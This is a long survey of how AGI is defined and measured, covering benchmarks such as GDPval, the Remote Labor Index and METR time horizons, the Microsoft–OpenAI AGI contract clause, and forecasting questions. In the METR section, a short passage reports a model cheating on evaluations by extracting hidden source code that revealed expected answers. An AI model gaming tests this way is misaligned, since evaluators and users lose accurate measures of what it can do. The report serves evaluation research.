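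Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want to scrutinize that system further, because no sample includes the full range of human ability. They do not say which profile would count as AGI.

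Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is hard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do it. The true share must be larger, because people who score well on one faculty tend to score well on the others, but many people whom nobody would call deficient would still fall below the median on at least one.

Percentiles also don't remove the problem of averaging. Each faculty contains many tasks, so testers still have to combine the task results into one score before ranking it. Burnell and colleagues suggest either a simple aggregate or item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for how hard each question is. They also ask testers to report how uncertain each score is, which would be an improvement on the single 57 per cent figure, which has no margin of error.

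The profiles in the paper belong to invented systems, because many of the necessary tests did not yet exist. To get more tests, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. It ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and covered the five faculties with the biggest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, the contest arose from the complaint that current benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning.

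One of the four main winners was GAUGE, a test of metacognition made by researchers at Eros Innovation, which announced the win in *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026). GAUGE questions a model over several turns about mathematics, logic and facts. It checks how well the model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when unsure, since a model could do well on one and badly on the other. The researchers tested eight models from four families, but the announcement gives no scores. Such a test fills one gap in the framework, but it cannot supply a percentile until people have taken it too.

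Google DeepMind followed this with a test of consistency. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the company released 544 prompts on Kaggle on 24 November 2026 to test whether a model answers simple, everyday questions correctly every time rather than just once. A three-week contest offers $50,000 in prizes to people who find more tasks that leading models get wrong. The benchmark tests for the inconsistency that Hassabis complained about, which a profile of averages can easily miss. A model that gets an easy question right nine times in ten looks strong on average but would be too unreliable for use in a pharmacy.

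### Levels of AGI

An earlier Google DeepMind proposal, *Levels of AGI*, grades systems instead of asking whether or not they are AGI. Burnell and colleagues say it treats intelligence as continuous and requires a system to be highly capable and highly general. Three of its authors also worked on the 2026 framework.

The proposal is a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each grade has narrow and general versions. For instance, the chess computer Deep Blue was a narrow virtuoso system, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was an emerging general one.

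These grades are more informative than a single threshold. Two people who disagree about whether a system is AGI might still agree that it is general and competent but not expert. They would first have to agree on the tasks, though, which the proposal does not specify.

The grid has only two values for generality, narrow and general. Suppose one system is competent at 40 kinds of office work and another at 400. If both count as general, they get the same grade for generality. If the line falls between them, a small gain in breadth can turn a narrow system into a general one. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel avoid this in their 2025 scheme for describing AI agents by dividing generality into several grades. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) also favour degrees, describing what makes a system an agent along five dimensions, including autonomy and the ability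 to learn.

A scale with more levels of generality would better describe systems with uneven abilities, but someone would still have to decide what counts as one kind of task. For example, writing a contract and writing a poem could count as one kind or two.

### Whether human tests suit machines

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists have spent decades checking this for tests given to people, but their results do not necessarily apply to machines, which may reach the same answers in other ways.

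AI systems may, for example, have seen the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies sometimes "juice" their scores by training on questions very similar to the test. They advise testers to rephrase questions or write new ones like them, and they keep their own Raven puzzles private. Rephrasing exposes a system that has memorised the wording, but it helps much less when a company has trained its system on thousands of similar problems, as may have happened with the ARC puzzles. Burnell and colleagues rely on private tests and outside auditors, which is safer but makes it harder for other researchers to check the results.

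Test questions can also be faulty. One arithmetic example from Hendrycks and colleagues describes a company with 200 employees that hires 20 more each month and pays everyone $4,000 a month, and asks how much it pays in total after three months. The official answer, $2,880,000, is correct only if new employees receive a full month's pay in the month they are hired. If they start at the end of the month, the answer is $2,640,000. The test that includes this example has a pass mark of 95 per cent, so a few ambiguous questions would do little harm. If there were many, a careful system could fail while one that had memorised the official answers passed.

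Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their definition consists of tasks, not sets of questions. Testers can use the best questions available at the time, and a good score on any one set is usually necessary but not enough. In arithmetic, algebra and geometry, however, their appendix gives full marks for a high enough score on a named public test, subject to checks for memorisation. They also expect people to grade systems themselves and arrive at different totals. This flexibility keeps the definition from becoming outdated, but it makes comparisons over time unreliable. If another group gave a new model 70 per cent using other questions, part of its lead over GPT-5 could come from the questions or the graders.

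Some tests may measure a different ability in a machine than in a person, even when every question is new and correct. One item asks how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". This is a simple reading test for a person, but a language model receives text in chunks that usually contain several letters, so the question mainly tests whether it has learned how the chunks are spelled. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues treat the direct reading of text as a separate kind of perception.

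Another item uses the Stroop effect. People take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour, because reading interferes with naming. To earn a point for naming objects quickly, a system must show a delay of less than 90 milliseconds. A machine might show no delay because reading does not interfere with its naming, so it could earn the point even if it named everything slowly.

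Speed is generally difficult to compare. Hendrycks and colleagues make it a tenth of the total AGI score, so a company could raise a system's score by buying faster chips. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed separately, because it depends partly on a machine's hardware and network connection.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object to the assumption that good test scores reveal an underlying trait called intelligence. They show that models with higher scores on the ARC puzzles do not always do better on LMArena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer, or on tasks such as answering questions and extracting information. These results are a reason not to predict everyday usefulness from ARC scores, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence, since voters may prefer a friendly answer to a correct one.

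Dhar and colleagues instead propose measuring generality by a model's performance across many tasks and levels of difficulty. Under part of their formula, a model scores as more general if its successes fall within a narrower range of difficulty. A model that solved only the easiest tasks would therefore look more general than one that solved both easy and hard tasks, so the formula makes sense only for comparing models of roughly equal ability.

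Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They accept that reasoning tests such as Raven's matrices, which predict people's scores on other mental tests well, may not do the same for AI. They therefore treat the puzzles only as a test of abstract reasoning and give all ten abilities equal weight, because they do not know which matter most in a machine. Equal weighting is a reasonable response to that uncertainty, but it does not justify the choice of categories, which come from patterns in human scores. If machines' abilities correlate in other ways, a good list for machines might look quite different.

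It is also unclear how well these profiles predict practical performance. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle when interacting with people, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate such links. They recommend that anyone planning to use a system for a particular job also test it on that job.

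## Defining AGI by the human work it could replace

Some definitions are based on whether a machine could do people's jobs, rather than on which abilities make up intelligence. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace Turing's game. A program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers can measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines do acceptably. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as harder than the coffee test and the robot student test. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so a machine would need a body to pass. Nilsson argued for general systems that people could teach, as they teach a new employee, rather than a separate program for each job.

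OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is stricter than Nilsson's standard in one respect, because the systems must outperform humans rather than just do acceptable work. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeated the company's mission in April 2026 without defining AGI again, and the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Some forecasting surveys use similar definitions but also require machines to do the work more cheaply.

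### What the charter leaves open

"Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, 55 cleaners and carers each work 20 hours a week at $15 an hour, 30 clerks work 40 hours at $30, and 15 engineers and lawyers work 45 hours at $80. The table shows how much of the town's work a machine covers if it outperforms some of these groups.

| The machine outperforms | Jobs | Hours | Wages |
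|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and lawyers | 15% | 23% | 51% |
| Engineers, lawyers and clerks | 45% | 63% | 85% |

A machine that outperforms only the engineers and lawyers is already AGI if work is counted by wages, but if it is counted by jobs, even a machine that also outperforms the clerks falls short. If the definition excludes physical work, the cleaners and carers no longer count, and this second machine covers 100 per cent of the remaining work. The charter does not specify whether physical work counts, or whether "economically valuable" work includes unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

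"Outperform" could refer to quality alone or to quality relative to price. A machine that drafts better contracts than a lawyer but costs ten times as much would replace few lawyers. "Highly autonomous" rules out constant supervision, but it is unclear whether a system that needs an hour of expert checking for every day of work would qualify.

Human work also changes over time. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) note in *Remote Labor Index* that electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but could not do the jobs those people took next. A definition based on the jobs of 2018 is therefore easier to meet than one based on the work people are still paid to do after automation.

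### GDPval

OpenAI has built a test that follows the charter fairly closely. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60 per cent of the work is digital. Workers in these 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. American wages totalled roughly $10 trillion in 2024, so even a machine that mastered all 44 occupations would not cover most work, measured by wages.

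Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of which is by a human expert. Each comparison takes over an hour. Removing the labels does not always hide the author, since xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 per cent.

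The score is the share of comparisons that the machine wins or ties. Because ties count in its favour, a machine as good as the experts would score somewhat above 50 per cent. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 per cent. Some failures were easy to fix. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work removed the stray black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDF files. Together with some changes to the harness, the prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five points.

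*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent by February 2026, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. OpenAI has since moved to other tests. Its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists several measures of professional work but not GDPval. In November the company reported results on an internal successor, GDPval v2, which has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the newest Astra leads its predecessor by 6.2 points, but a gain on a private test, without the underlying scores, does not show how close the model is to human professionals.

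### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used work that freelancers had already completed. They bought most of their projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept 240 after checking them. Each project has a client's brief, any files needed and the professional's finished work. In one, a jeweller has to redesign an engagement ring with a stone of a different cut. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less. The average price was $633.

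Three judges compare the machine's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the machine's work is at least as good as the professional's. Human performance has no separate score, and a second freelancer given the same briefs would presumably not reach 100 per cent either.

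Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the judges are reliable, because nearly all the machines' work failed. Two judges who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would agree about 94 per cent of the time. Agreement will be better evidence when machines succeed more often.

In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Those projects made up only 1.2 per cent of the total value, because Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper ones. GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more, $1,180 against $858, so counting projects rather than money can change how real systems rank.

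By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest automation rate, at 15.8 per cent. An earlier figure of 16.1 per cent covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before testing ended. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* points out that the rate would still be 14.6 per cent if the model had failed the remaining 22.

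Part of the improvement may come from the harness rather than the models. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each model had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whereas Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives $30 as the earlier limit. The comparison with 2025 therefore shows what the best available system could do at each date, not how much the models alone improved.

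The researchers also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 per cent. One project shows why judging is hard to automate. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom. The three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, but a judge could only see this by opening the design file.

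### Why the two tests disagree

The table gives the best published scores at three dates.

| Date | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| July 2026 | – | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

In February 2026, a reader could conclude from the GDPval column alone that machines had caught up with professionals, and from the other column that they could do almost no freelance work.

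Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing tasks that usually produce documents or spreadsheets. The freelance projects mostly produce visual or audio work, such as animations, building plans or music. Brand and Burnham say that AI systems are weaker at such tasks than at text.

They also mention the longer human working times, but later evidence counts against this explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that the newer models did not succeed less often on freelance projects that took people longer and, if anything, succeeded slightly more often. The models still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A third test, APEX-Agents, uses tasks from banking, consulting and law that take people only about two hours, yet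 the best score in February was 30 per cent. Its folders contain many irrelevant files, although its makers also chose tasks that models found difficult.

The tests also use different grading standards. A GDPval grader chooses the better of two pieces of work, while a judge of a freelance project decides whether a client would accept the result. The difference probably mattered less in 2025, when many failures would have been obvious under either standard. One system delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and 17.6 per cent of the AI systems' deliverables had problems such as corrupt or empty files.

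Neither test represents all paid work. To apply the charter's definition, someone would have to decide how much of the economy resembles an insurance report and how much resembles an animation, and weight the scores to match. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence for text-based work. They collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks and found that AI improved gradually across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. If other work follows the same pattern, the share of work that machines can do will pass half without any obvious turning point.

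### METR's time horizon

METR, whose survey of AGI definitions appears in the first section, measures how long a task can be before a model starts failing at it. Its original suite contained 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from a few seconds to many hours of human work. METR measured each task's difficulty by how long skilled people took to complete it, or by an estimate if no one had finished. Models attempted the same tasks, and a program usually checked their answers.

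METR then fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is the same distance as going from ten hours to twenty. The curve can be written as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, P(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, and k determines how steeply that chance falls as t increases. H is the 50 per cent time horizon, since P is one half when t equals H.

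On this suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures give a k of about 0.58, so the ratio of successes to failures falls by a third each time the task length doubles. The other rows of this table follow from the formula.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
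| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The 80 per cent horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability, and the gap is wide because Opus 4.5's success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50 per cent horizon than Opus 4.5, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but a longer 80 per cent horizon, at 32 minutes. Which model is ahead therefore depends on how often the user can tolerate failure. Work that is right half the time can be useful if a test immediately exposes mistakes, but it is much less useful if checking it takes as long as doing it.

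A horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them in minutes. The figure applies to tasks like those in the suite, so it does not mean that the model can do half of everything people do in an afternoon. The Center for AI Safety's results show that human time is a poor guide to difficulty in other kinds of work. The estimate is also imprecise, as METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

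### Beyond 16 hours

In January 2026 METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 longer than eight hours, up from 14. Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model had not changed. A correction to the statistics in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in May METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

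This is because the suite has few tasks near or above that length, so a few results largely determine the curve's position. Suppose a model has a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's and a horizon of 16 hours. If its success rate at that length were 60 per cent instead of 50, its horizon would be about 32 hours. With ten tasks of that length, solving one more would raise the success rate by that much. If a model solved every task in the suite, the results would show only that its horizon was longer than those tasks.

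Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested on its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon was much higher when METR counted such attempts as successes rather than failures.

METR has since turned to longer and less structured tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five such tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget and a test of conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with a broader update. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's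 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programs that a computer checks automatically, but they have no automatic way to check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

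### Tasks and jobs

The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* asks whether AI can "hold down a job". The main objection to all three measures is that they test something narrower than this, because a job is more than a series of tasks. An employee knows the organisation, finds out what needs doing, takes responsibility for the result and gets better at the job over months.

The tests leave out much of this by design. GDPval puts the necessary information in the request, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request included less of it. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on conversations with other people or on much unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work with clients or teams. A task can also look long because the person timed on it was unfamiliar with the work. In METR's 2025 paper on time horizons, outside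 contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could replace whole professions. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* similarly notes that models soon beat GDPval's human baseline, while AI's effect on the economy remained small. This is good evidence that the score does not measure the share of jobs automated, although slow adoption by firms could also explain the small effect.

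Defenders of the task-based approach can reply that the missing parts of a job are tasks too, and that longer, less structured tests will include them. A machine that can spend three months on a project, question the client and correct its own mistakes can do most of a consultant's job. Mazeika and colleagues add that a system able to do all current remote work, without special preparation for the test, would probably also have the general abilities needed for new jobs.

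Newer tests suggest this approach can detect some of the missing abilities. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which has tasks from 11 fields, an eight-hour limit and realistic working environments. In finance, the system has to find what it needs among thousands of files. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). The scores probably understate ability somewhat, because safety filters blocked models in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Still, the gap between these scores and GDPval's 74 per cent suggests that much of the difficulty lies in parts of the work that simpler tests leave out.

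But there are practical limits to lengthening the tasks. The 240 freelance projects represent more than 6,000 hours of human work. The same number of three-month projects would take about 115,000 hours, not counting the time needed to judge the results. By the time researchers had collected the human baselines, the models they wanted to test might be out of date. Responsibility is even harder to include in a test. A test can show whether a system notices and corrects its mistakes, but not whether a client would accept the system as the party to blame when something goes wrong.

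Another option is to measure AI in real workplaces. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that systems handle much shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart suggests. At 80 per cent success, he says, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of that chart predicted. Such data reflect the messiness of real work, but staff choose which tasks to give the machine. If they give a better model harder tasks of the same length, the success rate can stay flat even though the model's ability has improved. To tell whether ability had improved, a company would have to give each new model some of the same tasks it gave the last one.

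## AGI as a condition in contracts and forecasts

In 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract under which some of Microsoft's rights would end when AGI arrived. Researchers can leave the exact threshold for AGI open, but the parties to such a contract must settle whether and when it has been reached, because money depends on the answer. Forecasters also need a rule for deciding when AGI has arrived so that they can score their predictions.

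### The original clause

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Their contract remained private until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item about the trial, reports that the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. The contract therefore left open the same questions about which work counts and how to measure it.

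In November 2023 VentureBeat reported, citing OpenAI's website, that the six-member board of the nonprofit controlling OpenAI would determine when the company had "attained AGI". Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI. Any system the board judged to be AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that giving a board such a specific decision was unusual but that he saw no legal obstacle. He also warned that Microsoft's commercial interests could conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

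The Information reported in 2025 that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Unless AGI was declared, Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2030. By 2025 Microsoft had built products such as its assistant Copilot on that technology, so losing access would have been costly.

### The reported profit threshold

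In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had made the condition more specific (summary quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under the reported terms, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put this at about $100 billion. The companies' announcements about their partnership since October 2025 do not mention the figure.

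Court records make it plausible that the AGI threshold was tied to caps on investors' profits. According to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw, Microsoft's investments of 2019, 2021 and 2023 gave it rights to profits of up to $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion respectively, or $92 billion in all. Other early investors could account for the rest of the threshold. The largest cap was due to rise by 20 per cent a year from January 2025, so a threshold tied to the caps would have risen each year too. However, the order does not connect the caps with AGI.

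Press reports disagree about how the profit figure related to the contract's definition of AGI. Willison suggests it became the definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an extra requirement, on top of outperforming people at most valuable work. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing* describes the board's decision that AGI had arrived and a "business milestone" based on profit as two separate triggers.

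These readings can give opposite results. A narrow OpenAI system that could earn $100 billion from advertising would have ended Microsoft's rights if profit was the definition of AGI or a separate trigger, but not if profit was an extra requirement. A general system that could do most work but had little prospect of profit would have ended them only if the board's decision was enough by itself.

The reported profit threshold might have been no easier to check than a claim about most human work. It concerned OpenAI's ability to generate the money, so the company might not have needed to earn it first. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Declaring AGI before then would have relied on a sales forecast, which Microsoft could have disputed as easily as a claim about intelligence.

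### The dispute and the expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm and needed Microsoft's approval. Reuters' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025) reported that Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause from their contract and that OpenAI had refused. According to The Decoder, Microsoft was withholding its approval as leverage. The Decoder also relayed a report that the contract barred Microsoft from building its own AGI until 2030. OpenAI also had a reason to settle, because $20 billion of planned investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year, according to Outlook Business.

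The companies announced a settlement on 28 October 2025. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), the company would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. This addressed Microsoft's worry, reported by Fortune (2025), that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. The announcement named no panel members and gave no definition of AGI for them to apply. OpenAI also kept control of the timing, because the panel could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made.

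The panel's decision would have fewer consequences than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. A panel verdict that AGI had been reached would still end OpenAI's obligation to pay Microsoft a percentage of its revenue, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early. Microsoft also gained permission to pursue AGI independently, with limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration.

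In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether AGI had been achieved were unchanged, but they still did not publish the definition.

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced another agreement, without mentioning AGI. Its payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause has been removed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal. The inference is sound for the payments and the licence to models and products, because both now have fixed end dates. The table compares the terms at each stage. The first column combines OpenAI's account with press reports, and the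 other two come from the companies' announcements.

| Right or payment | Before October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Reportedly through 2030, excluding AGI | Through 2032, including later models; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Not stated | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
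| Sale of OpenAI's models to software developers | Not stated | Only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Not stated | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The clause ended over a commercial dispute, without any ruling on AGI. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service had prompted the talks, because Microsoft feared the plan would breach the Azure contract. A fixed date was more useful to both companies than a condition they might have to fight over.

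The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, citing The Information, reports that Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on the company either listing its shares or reaching AGI. The column also raises the question of how to measure performance at economically valuable work if legal or ethical concerns kept a system out of use. A panel could use tests such as GDPval instead, though they cover only part of the economy.

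### How forecasting questions define AGI

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two long-running questions about AGI. Each requires one system to pass several tests, and the system must be unified enough to, for example, explain its answers. A developer therefore cannot meet the conditions with a collection of separate programs.

The question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass a typed Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize and score at least 90 per cent on a test of ambiguous sentences that take common sense to understand. The system must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn to explore every room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play.

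The tests in the question on the "first general AI system" are harder. Judges have two hours to identify the machine, and can send pictures and sound as well as text. The system must also control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions, average 90 per cent on a broad test of knowledge with at least 75 per cent in each subject, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

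Such rules are specific, but a system could meet them long before anyone proved it. For instance, the first question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a company that trained its model on much of the internet would struggle to show that it complied. Metaculus's forecasts therefore depend partly on whether anyone will run and document the tests.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and asked about the feasibility of automation rather than its adoption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude intrinsic advantages of being human, such as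 being accepted as a juror. The survey only collects opinions, so it has no judge or test to determine when either point is reached.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a different definition in its 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It required AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute asked its panel of experts when most panellists would agree that such a system existed, and put the same question to superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Like the Microsoft contract, the survey relies on a panel of experts to judge whether AGI exists, but the institute published its definition.

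The table gives the most recent median found for each question. For AI Impacts, the median is the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50 per cent chance.

| Question | What machines must do | Date of forecast | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass four tests of conversation, common sense, mathematics and game-playing | July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
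| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car | July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Late 2023 | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | Late 2023 | 2116 | None stated |
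| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The wording does not explain all of the 88-year span between the medians, because the forecasters also differ and the AI Impacts answers are almost three years old. The two Metaculus dates, which are four years apart, make a better comparison because they come from the same website on the same day, though not necessarily from the same users. The model car probably explains much of that gap, because robots have improved more slowly than programs that answer written questions.

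Under OpenAI and Microsoft's October 2025 terms, the panel's verdict was the only announced end point for the revenue share. If these forecasts were right, a panel using Metaculus's weaker definition would have ended the payments in 2028, while one using the institute's definition might have let them continue until about 2050.

### Tasks and occupations

The 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates is much harder to explain. Most occupations seem to consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Full automation of labour would then have to be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence by any given year, and its median date could be no later.

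Grace and colleagues point out that the relation between tasks and occupations is debatable. Someone who thinks a job is more than a series of short, separate tasks can consistently expect machines to do every task decades before they can do every job. But a literal reading of "every task" also includes coordinating the other tasks.

Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one necessarily gave contradictory answers. But the questions were assigned at random, so differences between the two sets of respondents should be small, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap also appeared in earlier surveys by the same group, with medians of 2061 and 2138 in the 2016 survey and 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey.

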